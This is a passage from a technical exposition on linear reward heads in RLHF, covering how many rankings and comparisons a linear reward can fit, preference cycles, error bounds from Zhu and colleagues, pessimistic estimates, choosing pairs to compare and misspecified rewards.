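Requiring a gap of at least 1 excludes θ = 0, which would tie all the responses. The size of the gap doesn't matter, because any θ that ranks all the pairs correctly can be scaled up until its smallest gap is at least 1. Testing a complete ranking of m responses requires only the m − 1 pairs of neighbours. Nasipuri and colleagues limit each weight to between −1 and 1, so the size of the required gap does matter in their version. An attainable ranking can fail their test if weights that small can't produce the gap.

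When no linear reward can reproduce a ranking, one may still order most of the pairs correctly. In an example from Nasipuri and colleagues, four responses have a single feature with values −3, −2, −1 and 60, and an annotator ranks them, from best to worst, as −1, −2, 60, −3. No weight reproduces this ranking, but any positive weight gets four of the six pairs right, and any negative weight gets two. With many features, finding the θ that gets the fewest pairs wrong is much harder than checking whether one gets them all right. Nasipuri and colleagues write the harder problem as an integer program and solve an approximation to it.

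### Counting the attainable rankings

Nasipuri and colleagues note that if three responses differ in a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2, a linear reward can rank them in only two of the six possible orders. A positive weight ranks them 2, 1, 0, and a negative weight ranks them 0, 1, 2. The other four orders put the response with value 1 first or last.

With two features, we can count the possible rankings by turning θ through a full circle. Two responses swap places whenever θ becomes perpendicular to their feature difference, which happens twice per turn. Since m responses form m(m − 1)/2 pairs, at most m(m − 1) different rankings appear. For ten responses, that is at most 90 of the 3,628,800 possible orderings.

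The responses reach this maximum only if they are in general position, meaning that no special alignment makes separate swaps coincide. Cover's definition rules out alignments such as three points on a line or four in a plane, but the number of attainable orders also falls below the maximum if two feature differences are parallel. For example, the embeddings of the short and long answers to casual and technical questions form a square. No three of them lie on a line, but opposite sides are parallel, so a linear reward can produce only 8 of the 24 orders instead of the maximum of 12.

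With more features, each pair of responses defines a hyperplane in the space of weight vectors, made up of every θ that ties the pair. These hyperplanes divide the space into regions, and each region corresponds to one ranking. A new response adds a hyperplane for each of the m − 1 responses already there. Each new hyperplane passes through Q(m−1, d−1) of the existing regions and cuts them in two, which gives Cover's recurrence:

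Q(m,d) = Q(m−1, d) + (m−1) · Q(m−1, d−1)

The starting values are Q(2,d) = 2 and, for m ≥ 2, Q(m,1) = 2. Bennett, in *Determination of the Number of Independent Parameters of a Score Matrix*, had already found the same recurrence while studying how many ways linear functions of d factors can rank a group of people. For ten responses in general position it gives:

| Features | Attainable rankings | Share of all rankings |
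|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.00006% |
| 2 | 90 | 0.0025% |
| 3 | 1,742 | 0.05% |
| 5 | 128,288 | 3.5% |
| 7 | 1,575,648 | 43% |
| 8 | 2,903,040 | 80% |
| 9 | 3,628,800 | 100% |

When the number of features d is fixed, the share of possible rankings that a linear reward can produce shrinks toward zero as the number of responses m grows. Ge and colleagues show that the number of attainable rankings is m^O(d), or at most m raised to some constant multiple of d. The total number of rankings, m!, grows much faster. For 100 responses and ten features, a linear reward can produce fewer than 10²⁸ of about 10¹⁵⁸ rankings.

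Rankings become unavailable more gradually than Nasipuri and colleagues suggest. They write that most are unavailable whenever m exceeds d + 1, but with ten responses and eight features, m is d + 2 and only a fifth are unavailable. Cover also shows that the attainable share equals the probability of a certain result in a series of biased coin tosses. For 4,096 features, this implies that a random ranking has an even chance of being attainable at about 4,104 responses. By 4,120 responses, almost no rankings are attainable.

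### Why the limit rarely binds within one prompt

When d + 1 or fewer responses are in general position, a linear reward can rank them in any order. Subtracting one response's embedding from each of the others leaves at most d vectors zᵢ, which are linearly independent, so the equations θ · zᵢ = cᵢ have a solution for any numbers cᵢ. These numbers are the score gaps between the subtracted response and the others, so choosing them sets the order. With 4,096 features, this covers up to 4,097 responses to a single prompt.

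InstructGPT's labelers ranked at most nine answers per prompt, far fewer than the number of dimensions in the embedding. A linear head can even favor the medium-length answer among three answers to one prompt, if their embeddings don't lie on a line. It can do this using another feature, such as tone, but the same weights may not work for the next prompt.

The same θ has to serve every prompt, so linearity becomes restrictive when there are many prompts. Nine responses to one prompt contribute up to eight independent feature differences, so 512 prompts can use up all 4,096 dimensions. InstructGPT's labelers ranked responses to about 33,000 prompts. If each prompt had its own θ, the conflict between casual and technical questions would disappear, because the weight on "long" could be negative for a casual question and positive for a technical one.

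There are two exceptions within a single prompt. First, responses that differ in only one respect, such as copies of an answer padded to different lengths, may have embeddings close to a line. A linear reward may then be unable to rank a medium-length copy above both a shorter and a longer one. Second, a policy can generate far more responses to a prompt than people compare, so limits that didn't show up in the training comparisons can matter once the policy is optimized for high reward.

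### How many comparisons d weights can fit

Most preference data consist of separate comparisons, so it helps to count those too. Label each comparison by which response won. There are 2ⁿ ways to label n comparisons, and a labelling is attainable if some θ agrees with all of it. Cover's counting theorem, published in 1965, gives the number of attainable labellings when every set of d feature differences is linearly independent:

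C(n,d) = 2 · [ (n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d−1) ]

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, sets out a short proof by induction. Suppose a new comparison joins n existing ones. For some labellings of the old comparisons, a θ that fits them is exactly perpendicular to the new feature difference. Tilting that θ slightly either way fits both possible labels for the new comparison, so each of these old labellings produces two new ones. The rest produce only one. A θ perpendicular to a given vector can move in only d − 1 dimensions, so C(n, d−1) old labellings count twice:

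C(n+1, d) = C(n,d) + C(n, d−1)

When n is at most d, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and equals 2ⁿ, so d weights can fit any labels on up to d comparisons. When n = 2d, the included coefficients add up to exactly half the total, so d weights can fit half of all possible labellings. For d = 4,096, these thresholds are 4,096 and 8,192 comparisons.

Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, describes this as a capacity of two patterns per weight. If we keep adding comparisons with random labels until no θ fits them all, a reward with d weights fits 2d comparisons on average. When d is in the thousands, the share of labellings that some θ can fit drops abruptly around 2d. With 4,096 weights, it drops from all but about 5 in a million at 7,800 comparisons to only about 5 in a million at 8,600.

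For a head with 4,096 weights, perfect accuracy on 4,096 training pairs is therefore no evidence that people's preferences are linear in the embedding. It also doesn't determine what the head will predict for new pairs. If every attainable set of labels is equally likely, then after 8,192 perfectly fitted comparisons there is still a 98% chance that some weights that fit all the training data predict one winner for a new comparison and others predict the other. After 12,288 comparisons, the chance is still about one half.

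Real preferences are more regular than coin flips, and training does not choose at random among the weights that fit. Cover's 1964 report sets both facts aside. A head may therefore predict new comparisons well even though different weights fit the training comparisons, but only comparisons held out from training can show that it does. Even good predictions don't prove the exact linearity that many theorems assume, which is called the realisable case. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) points out that fitting a linear head does not by itself establish this assumption.

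Real embeddings also tend to have less capacity than these numbers suggest, because their structure is low-dimensional. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) notes that the general position assumption usually fails for such data. It divides the data into pieces and shows that the capacity is twice the smallest number of dimensions that any piece spans. If all the feature differences lay in a 500-dimensional subspace, the capacity would be 1,000 comparisons, however long the embedding. Curvature can raise the capacity, since a parabola is a one-dimensional curve but spans two dimensions. Feature differences from the same ranking are also linearly dependent, because the difference between a and c is the sum of the a–b and b–c differences.

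Nasipuri and colleagues took 500 questions, each with four statements that five people had ranked, and represented every statement by a 768-dimensional embedding. A linear reward fitted by their method reversed only 1.4% of the majority preferences. This close fit is weak evidence that the preferences were linear, because 768 weights can fit 1,536 random comparisons on average, and the data amount to only about 1,500, since three neighbouring pairs determine a ranking of four. A linear reward trained on the same data with the Bradley-Terry loss reversed 17.5% of the majority preferences. Most of those errors came from the choice of weights, since other weights on the same features avoided them.

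### What no scalar reward can express

No reward model that gives each response a single number can represent cyclic preferences. If people prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, the scores would have to satisfy r(a) > r(b) > r(c) > r(a), which is impossible for a linear head, a nonlinear head or a fully trained network. Majority votes can produce such a cycle even when each annotator has a consistent ranking.

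Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if there are no ties, scores can rank every pair of responses as the majority does unless the majority preferences contain a cycle. Without a cycle, the majority preferences form a single ranking, and any scores that decrease down the ranking reproduce it. They also show that three of the responses in any cycle form a cycle themselves, so checking triples is enough.

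Gordan's theorem helps to separate cycles from the limits of linearity. The feature differences around a cycle always cancel:

(φ(a) − φ(b)) + (φ(b) − φ(c)) + (φ(c) − φ(a)) = 0

This holds for every φ, because each embedding appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. In the example of casual and technical questions, each of the four answers appears only once, so the sum is zero only because of the particular feature values. Adding the product feature changes those values and removes the conflict. Nasipuri and colleagues treat the weights μᵢ as a flow between responses. A response's net flow is the total weight of the comparisons it wins minus the total weight of those it loses. If the net flow is zero for every response, the preferences contain a cycle and no embedding can remove the conflict. Otherwise, the cancellation depends on the embedding, and different features could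 prevent it.

People normally compare only responses to the same prompt, so every preference cycle lies within one prompt. If each prompt appears in only one comparison, the dataset can't contain a cycle, so some scalar reward ranks every pair correctly. A linear reward may still fail to do so because it uses the same weights for every prompt.

The Bradley-Terry model also restricts probabilities, even when the preferences contain no cycles. Suppose 90% of people prefer a to b and 90% prefer b to c. Each preference requires a score gap of log 9, or about 2.2, so the gap between a and c must be about 4.4, and the model predicts that 98.8% of people prefer a to c. If the true figure is 95%, a scalar reward can rank the three responses correctly but can't match all three probabilities. More generally, as Dong and colleagues note, score differences around any loop of responses must add up to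 zero. In their example, people prefer each of three responses to the next around a loop with probability two thirds, so the log-odds add up to 3 log 2. A more expressive head or a better embedding can't remove this mismatch.

If a linear head misranks training pairs, a developer can check the preferences for cycles before concluding that linearity is the cause, because the check requires only the preference data.

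## How well the head can be learned from comparisons

Many different weight vectors can fit the same comparisons, so a good fit doesn't show that training has found the right one. The statistical theory of linear rewards describes how quickly the fitted weights approach the right ones as the number of comparisons grows. It is based on the assumption that some weight vector θ* gives the true reward of every response exactly, and that annotators choose between responses with the Bradley-Terry probabilities computed from those rewards.

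Zhu and colleagues worked out this case in 2023, and many later papers build on their results. They assume that every embedding has length at most L and that θ* has length at most B. Their estimate θ̂ is the weight vector of length at most B that minimises the Bradley-Terry loss.

### Measuring the error on the compared pairs

The theory measures the error in θ̂ with the covariance matrix of the feature differences in the data:

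Σ_D = (1/n) (z₁z₁ᵀ + … + z_nz_nᵀ)

This matrix defines a norm, ‖u‖_D = √(uᵀΣ_D u). For the error θ̂ − θ*, multiplying out gives

‖θ̂ − θ*‖²_D = (1/n) [((θ̂ − θ*) · z₁)² + … + ((θ̂ − θ*) · z_n)²]

Each term is the squared error in one score gap, so the norm is the root-mean-square error in the gaps of the training pairs. If it equals 0.1, the learned gaps on those pairs are typically within about 0.1 of the true ones.

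Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ C √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² )

The norm uses Σ_D + λI, where λ is a small positive number that makes the matrix invertible. C is a universal constant, and γ = 1/(2 + e^(LB) + e^(−LB)). When λ is close to zero, the bound is proportional to √(d/n). Halving the bound therefore requires four times as many comparisons, and doubling the embedding's length requires twice as many comparisons to keep the same bound.

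The first of the proof's three steps puts a lower bound on the curvature of the loss. For a pair with score gap t, the second derivative is σ(t)(1 − σ(t)) = 1/(2 + e^t + e^(−t)), which is 1/4 at t = 0 and falls towards zero as the gap widens. L and B limit the gaps, so the curvature never drops below a positive minimum, γ. Moving θ away from θ* by Δ therefore changes the average loss by the contribution from the slope at θ* plus at least an amount proportional to γ‖Δ‖²_D.

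The second step estimates the size of that slope, which would be zero with unlimited data. With n noisy choices, the slope is an average of n random vectors with mean zero, and its size in the matching norm is about √(d/n). In the third step, the loss at θ̂ can't exceed the loss at θ*, so the decrease from the slope must be at least as large as the increase from the curvature. That gives γ‖Δ‖² ≤ √(d/n) · ‖Δ‖, up to constants, and dividing by γ‖Δ‖ gives the bound.

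The norm does not measure error in directions where no training pair differs. If u is perpendicular to all the zᵢ, then ‖u‖_D = 0, and adding any multiple of u to θ̂ leaves the measured error unchanged. The norm also gives little weight to directions in which few pairs differ. If only one pair in 10,000 differs in some feature, and by one unit, an error of 5 in that feature's weight adds at most 0.05 to the norm.

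### A convergent estimate that picks the wrong response

Zhu and colleagues' central result is that θ̂ can converge in this norm while the policy that picks the highest-scoring response stays, on average, at least 0.1 below the best reward, however large n becomes. Their example has one prompt, four responses and three features. The third feature is zero for all four responses and serves only to let the weights sum to zero, as their convention requires. Suppose the first feature marks an answer that cites an invented source and the second marks a friendly tone. The true weights are θ* = (−1, 0.1, 0.9).

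Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between a₁ and a₂, which differ only in tone. The remaining comparison, between a₂ and a₃, is the only evidence about invented sources. The table shows the true rewards and, for large n and B = 2, the scores that training produces after each possible result of that comparison.

| Response | Features | True reward | Score if a₂ beats a₃ | Score if a₃ beats a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
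| a₁: friendly, invented source | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 | −1.36 |
| a₂: invented source only | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | 1.36 | −1.46 |
| a₃: neither | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₄: friendly only | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The true gap between a₂ and a₃ is −1, so the annotator picks a₂ with probability σ(−1), or about 27%. When that happens, raising the first weight lowers the loss on this pair and doesn't raise it on any other pair in the data. Training therefore raises the weight until it reaches the limit that B sets, at 1.36, although its true value is −1. The policy then picks a₁, whose true reward is 1 lower than a₄'s.

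Further comparisons of a₁ with a₂ only make the tone weight more accurate. The expected loss therefore approaches 0.27 as n grows. For n above 500, the appendix uses a cruder estimate, 0.26 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.13, which is enough to prove the claim.

Meanwhile, the measured error goes to zero as n grows. The first weight is wrong by 2.36, but it affects only one pair in n, so it contributes 2.36/√n to the norm, or 0.024 at 10,000 comparisons. Zhu and colleagues simulated the example with between 10 and 500 comparisons, 100 times at each size, and found that the error in θ̂ shrank but the policy did not improve.

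The failure occurs because the data barely cover one direction and picking the top-scoring response favours responses whose scores are too high. The same θ̂ would do well if it were used only to predict choices between pairs like a₁ and a₂.

### Pessimistic estimates

The remedy that Zhu and colleagues analyse is to judge each policy by the lowest value that the data make plausible. Let f be the right-hand side of the error bound. The confidence set contains every θ within distance f of θ̂, and it includes θ* with probability at least 1 − δ. Write φ(π) for the average embedding of a policy's responses and v for a fixed reference vector. The lowest value of the policy over the confidence set is

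(φ(π) − v) · θ̂ − f · ‖(Σ_D + λI)^(−1/2) (φ(π) − v)‖

The first term is the estimated reward relative to the baseline v, and the second is a penalty. Since the penalty uses the inverse of the covariance matrix, it is large when the policy's responses differ from v in directions that few comparisons cover. The norm that multiplies f therefore measures coverage, and smaller values mean better coverage.

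In the four-response example with v = 0, the penalty is zero for a₃, about f for a₄, and about √n · f for a₁ and a₂. Because f shrinks like 1/√n, the penalty on a₄ goes to zero as n grows, while the penalty on a₁ and a₂ stays roughly constant and outweighs their inflated scores. The pessimistic rule picks a₃ while f is above 0.1, losing 0.1 in reward, and switches to a₄ once f falls below 0.1.

The general guarantee is that the pessimistic policy's loss is at most

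C √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² ) · ‖(Σ_D + λI)^(−1/2) (φ(π*) − v)‖

where π* is the best policy. Only the coverage of π* appears, so the data don't have to cover every policy that training might consider. The reason is short. When the confidence set contains θ*, a pessimistic value never exceeds the true one. The chosen policy has the highest pessimistic value, so its true value is at least the pessimistic value of π*. Its loss can't exceed the amount by which pessimism undervalues π*, and good coverage keeps that amount small.

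The same argument works with any other policy in place of π*. If the comparisons cover the best policy badly but a decent one well, the pessimistic policy is at most slightly worse than the decent one. Zhu and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. Among problems where the coverage term is at most Λ, no method can guarantee a loss of smaller order than Λ√(d/n).

The reference vector v matters because comparisons determine only gaps between scores. In Zhu and colleagues' example of two responses with φ(a₀) = (1, 1) and φ(a₁) = (1, 0), the only nonzero entry of Σ_D is a 1 in the lower right corner. With v = 0 and λ = 0.0001, the coverage term for a₀ is about 100, and it grows without limit as λ shrinks. The guarantee is then too loose to be useful, even though the first feature is the same for both responses and can't affect the choice between them. With v = φ(a₁), the first feature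 cancels and the coverage term is at most 1.

Subtracting v shifts every policy's estimated reward by the same amount, so it changes the penalties but not the ranking by estimated reward. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v.

Computing the lowest value over a confidence set is easy for a linear reward but not for a large neural network. For networks, Zhu and colleagues point to approximations from offline reinforcement learning and to the KL penalty used for InstructGPT, which keeps the policy near text that the comparisons cover. They present their theorem as a reason to use such penalties.

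### What the bound is worth in numbers

A head might have d = 4,096 weights and be trained on n = 100,000 comparisons, with LB = 5. Then 1/γ is about 150 and √(d/n) is about 0.2, so the factor √(d/(γ²n)) is about 30. A feature difference is at most 2L long, so the assumptions already limit every score gap to between −10 and 10. Two such gaps can't differ by more than 20, so a bound of 30 on the typical error adds no information, even if C is only 1.

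The lemma also states a more favourable result than its proof supports. The proof requires 2LB in the exponents, again because of the length of feature differences, which makes the factor about 4,500. Even with γ as stated, reducing the factor to half a point would take about 370 million comparisons.

Most of the problem comes from using γ, the curvature of the most lopsided comparison allowed, for every comparison. *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (2025) notes that the corresponding constant in its own analysis can grow exponentially with the size of the features and weights. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) aims to remove this kind of dependence on the scale of the reward by changing which responses people compare.

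Ordinary large-sample statistics gives a smaller error. If annotators were close to evenly split on every pair, the curvature would be about 1/4 throughout, and the typical error in a score gap would be about √(4d/n), or 0.4 for the same head and data. This is an approximation for large n, not a guarantee, but it suggests that the theorem's bound is far larger than the error on typical data.

The theorem is therefore useful for predicting how the error scales, but not how large it is. Liu, Shi and Sun list embedding sizes from 768 numbers for the smallest GPT-2 to 12,288 for GPT-3. The theorem's rate implies that, other things being equal, a head on GPT-3's embeddings needs 16 times as many comparisons as one on the smallest GPT-2's to reach the same accuracy.

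### When the plain estimate is enough

Zhu and colleagues' counterexample concerns a policy that always picks the top-scoring response. RLHF normally includes a KL penalty, and Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, show that this changes the conclusion. The policy that maximises reward minus β times the KL divergence has a known form:

π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

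If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this policy's probability for any response is between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β) times the reference policy's. So however wrong the learned reward is, the policy can't move all its probability onto responses that the reference policy almost never produces. Wu and colleagues prove that, in this setting, if the data cover a single suitable policy, training on the plain estimate with no pessimistic correction brings the loss below ε with a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε. Without the KL penalty, the standard rate is 1/ε².

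Here the loss is the shortfall in the KL-penalised objective, not in reward alone. The constants are again a problem. In online learning, people compare new responses as training proceeds. Wu and colleagues' bound for this setting, in its version for general preferences, contains the factor e^(1/β), which is about 5 × 10²¹ at β = 0.02.

In *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, Kang (2026) proves that the expected loss of the policy that picks the top-scoring response falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, so reaching a loss of ε takes only about log(1/ε) of them. This seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues' result. The loss falls so quickly because the policy only has to identify the best response. Once the errors in the scores are smaller than that response's lead over the others, the policy picks it, and more precise scores would not change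 the choice.

The two theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about the data. Kang's comparisons are between responses drawn from the reference policy. If that policy generated each of the four responses in the counterexample with some fixed probability, the number of comparisons between a₂ and a₃ would grow in proportion to n instead of staying at one. The chance of learning the wrong sign would then soon be negligible.

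Kang also assumes that the best response scores higher than the second-best by at least some minimum margin under every reward function that training could return, not just the true one. The usual set of linear rewards, with every θ of length at most B, fails this condition because it includes θ = 0, which ties all the responses, and many other weight vectors that tie the top two. The theorem therefore covers linear rewards only if we first remove every θ that ties or nearly ties the top two responses.

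### Learning from rankings

InstructGPT's labelers ranked several responses at once. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to this case by treating a ranking as a series of choices: a person picks the best of the K responses, then the best of those left, and so on. With the responses numbered from best to worst, the probability of the ranking is the product, over j = 1, …, K, of

exp(r(x,y_j)) / (exp(r(x,y_j)) + … + exp(r(x,y_K)))

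A developer can maximise this likelihood directly or, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, treat the pairs from each ranking as separate comparisons. Splitting rankings into pairs is legitimate in the sense that, under Plackett-Luce, the probability that one response ranks above another is exactly the Bradley-Terry probability.

Zhu and colleagues prove that both estimates converge at the rate √(d/n), where n now counts rankings. The full likelihood is more accurate when n is large because splitting treats the pairs from one ranking as independent evidence when they are not. If a beats b and b beats c, then a must beat c. Nine responses give 36 pairs, and 36 independent comparisons could come out in about 69 billion ways, but there are only 362,880 ways to rank nine responses.

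In simulations by Zhu and colleagues with three random features and up to 500 rankings, the full likelihood had a smaller error than splitting the rankings into pairs for both K = 4 and K = 9, and its advantage was larger for K = 9. Its error bound is nevertheless larger, because it contains an extra factor of K⁴ under the square root, which multiplies the bound by 81 when K = 9. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a loose proof, and their simulations support that explanation. Neither estimate fixes the coverage problem, since a pairwise comparison is a ranking with K = 2.

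### Choosing which pairs to compare

If poor coverage is the danger, a developer can ask people about the pairs that would improve it most. Zhu and colleagues note that their bound suggests a simple rule: choose the prompt and the two responses whose feature difference z has the largest value of

zᵀ (Σ_D + λI)⁻¹ z

In the four-response example, this value is about n for the pair (a₂, a₃), which people compared once, and about 1 for the pair (a₁, a₂). The rule uses only the embeddings, so a developer can apply it before anyone has judged the responses.

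A related approach plans all the comparisons together. A D-optimal design spreads them over the available pairs to maximize the determinant of Σ_D. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that, by the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem, the value of zᵀΣ_D⁻¹z for the worst-covered available pair, which is the largest, is exactly d under this design. The error in any available score gap is then at most √d times the error in the norm. Finding the exact optimum for a fixed number of comparisons is a hard combinatorial problem, but efficient approximations exist.

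The optimal design for the four responses compares a₁ with a₃ half the time and a₂ with a₄ the other half. Each of these pairs differs in both tone and sourcing, so every comparison gives information about both weights. Σ_D is then the identity matrix on the two features that vary, and no pair has a value above 2.

How informative a comparison is depends on both coverage and how evenly people split between the two responses. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) uses the Fisher information, which weights each zzᵀ by the curvature σ(t)(1 − σ(t)). A pair on which 99% of people agree gets about one twenty-fifth of the weight of an evenly split pair. The true gap t is unknown, so the calculation must use a current estimate of θ. The method treats the input to a reward model's last layer as a known embedding, although the rest of that model may be nonlinear and trained.

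*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) compares several methods for selecting which pairs to label, using Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses and a linear head on a frozen Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. One method selects a pair only if the lower confidence limit on its score gap is below a threshold such as 0.1, which avoids pairs whose winner is already clear. The backbone is frozen because the experiment would no longer test the theory's bounds on how many comparisons each method needs if the features changed during training.

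The gain over choosing pairs at random may be modest. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (2024) extends the idea to lists of responses. In one experiment, its method reduced ranking errors fastest, but uniform random sampling was one of the methods close behind. For questions and answers, it builds features by multiplying entries of the question's embedding by entries of the answer's. Features of this kind resolved the conflict between casual and technical questions.

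### Sparse weights

The rate √(d/n) applies when all d weights might matter. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) shows that if only k of them are nonzero, the best achievable squared error falls from order d/n to order (k/n) · log(d/k). For d = 2,048 and k = 100, k · log(d/k) is about 300, so roughly a seventh as many comparisons would give the same error, ignoring constants.

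Trying every possible set of k features would achieve this rate but take far too long. A practical substitute adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero. With no further conditions, its squared error is of order √((k/n) · log d), which shrinks more slowly. The error improves to order (k/n) · log d if the comparisons cover reasonably well every direction dominated by a few features.

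Yao, He and Gastpar tested the penalty on a frozen Llama 3.2 1B with 2,048 features and two preference datasets. Following the theory, they set its strength to 0.5/√n without tuning it. Accuracy on held-out pairs rose by at least 3% compared with an unpenalised head. When they trained the backbone as well, the gain was 0.9%.

This is good evidence for penalising the weights, but weaker evidence that the true θ is sparse. With 800 comparisons and 2,048 weights, an unpenalised head can fit any labels, so other penalties might also have helped. The share of features in use also grew with the data, from about 4.5% at 800 comparisons to 7.5% at 3,200 on one dataset, whereas a truly sparse θ has a fixed number k of nonzero entries. Sparsity also depends on the embedding's coordinates, which are partly arbitrary, so a rotation can turn a θ with ten nonzero entries into one with thousands.

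### Bounds for the whole of RLHF

The results so far focus on the difficulty of learning the reward and assume that the best policy can then be found exactly. Li and colleagues instead analyse policy training. They keep the linear reward but assume access to the true reward of any response during training. In their bounds, n is the number of prompts, not comparisons, so their results don't replace Zhu and colleagues' theorems about learning θ from people's choices.

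Li and colleagues use policies of the form π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(θ · φ(x,y)), and training adjusts θ to maximise the KL-penalised reward averaged over the n prompts. The gradient of this objective is V(θ)(θ* − θ), where V(θ) is the covariance matrix of the embeddings of the policy's own responses, averaged over the prompts. If V(θ) is invertible for every θ, the gradient is zero only at θ*. They prove that when the features vary in every direction, a number of prompts proportional to d is enough to make V(θ) invertible for every θ with high probability. Training then recovers θ* exactly, but only because the rewards contain no noise.

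With real prompts, the features probably don't span the whole space. For that case, Li and colleagues assume that the part of any embedding outside the span of V shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Under this assumption, they show that replacing one training prompt barely changes the resulting policy's performance on any prompt, a property called algorithmic stability. The policy's shortfall on new prompts is therefore of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. In simulations with 24 and 32 features, the shortfall shrank at this rate.

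The bound is called dimension-free because the embedding's length, d, does not appear in the rate. But its constant depends on the smallest positive eigenvalue of V. The eigenvalues of V add up to at most L², so if the features span r dimensions, the smallest positive one is at most L²/r. This makes the bound at least proportional to √(r/n), so it still depends on the number of dimensions the features span.

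Running gradient ascent for T steps adds a term of order T^(−1/4) to the bound. For the stochastic version, which uses one prompt at a time, the term is of order T^(−1/8). Ignoring constants, matching the 1/√n rate therefore takes about n² steps of gradient ascent, or n⁴ steps of the stochastic version. For 10,000 prompts, that is about 10⁸ and 10¹⁶ steps, respectively.

Li and colleagues' analysis leaves out the errors of a learned reward model. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives bounds that account for one source of these errors, the shift between the responses used to train the reward model and those the policy later generates.

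### If the reward is not linear or the features are not known

The theorems about linear rewards all assume that θ* exists and that φ is known before the comparisons arrive. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* warns that its confidence bound does not automatically apply to reward models whose backbone is also trained, and that if the true reward isn't linear, some error may remain no matter how much preference data people provide. Li and colleagues also caution that in safety-critical uses, relying on their guarantees without allowing for a misspecified reward could lead people to underestimate alignment errors.

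Zhu and colleagues offer a partial answer in an appendix, where they extend their error bound to nonlinear rewards r_θ(x,y). The gradient of the reward with respect to the trained weights takes the place of the embedding. They assume limits on the size of the reward (α₀), on its gradient (α₁) and on its second derivatives (α₂). The new bound has an extra term under the square root:

(α₂/γ + α₁α₂B) B²

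The term disappears for a linear reward, where α₂ is zero, but otherwise it stays the same size however large n becomes. Zhu and colleagues leave open how to remove it. The term is also large unless the reward is very nearly linear in its weights. With rewards limited to between −5 and 5, 1/γ is about 22,000, so even with C = 1 and unlimited data, α₂B² would have to be below about 0.00001 to bring the bound on the typical error down to half a point.

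In this version d counts every trained weight. For a backbone with 7.5 billion weights and 100,000 comparisons, √(d/n) is about 270 before dividing by γ. The extension still assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces the true reward exactly. Under that assumption, Zhu and colleagues show that the true weights minimise the expected maximum-likelihood loss even when the reward is nonlinear, but this doesn't guarantee that training on finite data will find them. They list confidence bounds for features that change slowly during training as an open problem.

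## What a policy learns when the true reward is not linear

If no θ reproduces people's true reward, the maximum likelihood estimate still converges as comparisons accumulate, but the resulting reward model scores some responses too high or too low. Policy training then raises the probability of high-scoring responses, including any whose scores are too high.

An example with three responses to one prompt shows how this happens. Length is the only feature, and the responses have lengths 0, 1 and 2, which might represent a one-word reply, a paragraph and an essay. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and 0, so the paragraph is best. The reference policy produces them with probabilities 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01. Annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and make unlimited comparisons, so, unlike in the linear case, a shortage of data can't explain what goes wrong.

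### The closest linear reward depends on the pairs

Suppose a share p of annotators prefer y to y', and the reward model predicts q = σ(θ · z). With unlimited data, the average loss on this pair is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

The first term, H(p), measures how much annotators disagree and does not depend on θ. Training therefore minimises the sum of KL(p ‖ q) over all pairs, weighted by how often people compare each pair. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves this for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The algebra is the same for a linear reward.

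If the true reward is linear, one θ makes every term zero, and the weights have no effect on the answer. Otherwise θ is a compromise, and the weights decide which pairs it fits well. At the minimum,

Σ w (p − σ(θ · z)) z = 0

where w is the share of comparisons that involve the pair. In the length example, let the pairs be independent draws from the reference policy. About 94% of the pairs with two different lengths then set the one-word reply against the paragraph, 5% set it against the essay, and 1% set the paragraph against the essay. The equation becomes

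0.304 (0.731 − σ(θ)) + 0.0038 (0.269 − σ(θ)) + 0.032 (0.5 − σ(2θ)) = 0

and its solution is θ ≈ 0.80. The learned rewards are 0, 0.8 and 1.6, so the essay comes first.

This reward looks excellent on the kind of data used to fit it. It correctly ranks 98.8% of the reference-policy pairs in which one response is truly better, because nearly all of those pairs compare the one-word reply with the paragraph.

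With the same annotators and the same feature, different comparisons would have given a different θ. It would be 1 if the annotators compared only the one-word reply with the paragraph, −1 if they compared only the paragraph with the essay, and 0 if they compared all three pairs equally often.

### The policy that maximises a linear reward

The KL-penalised objective of RLHF's third stage has a closed-form solution, on which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, build their method. For any reward r, define

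π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and substituting gives, for every policy π and each prompt,

E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

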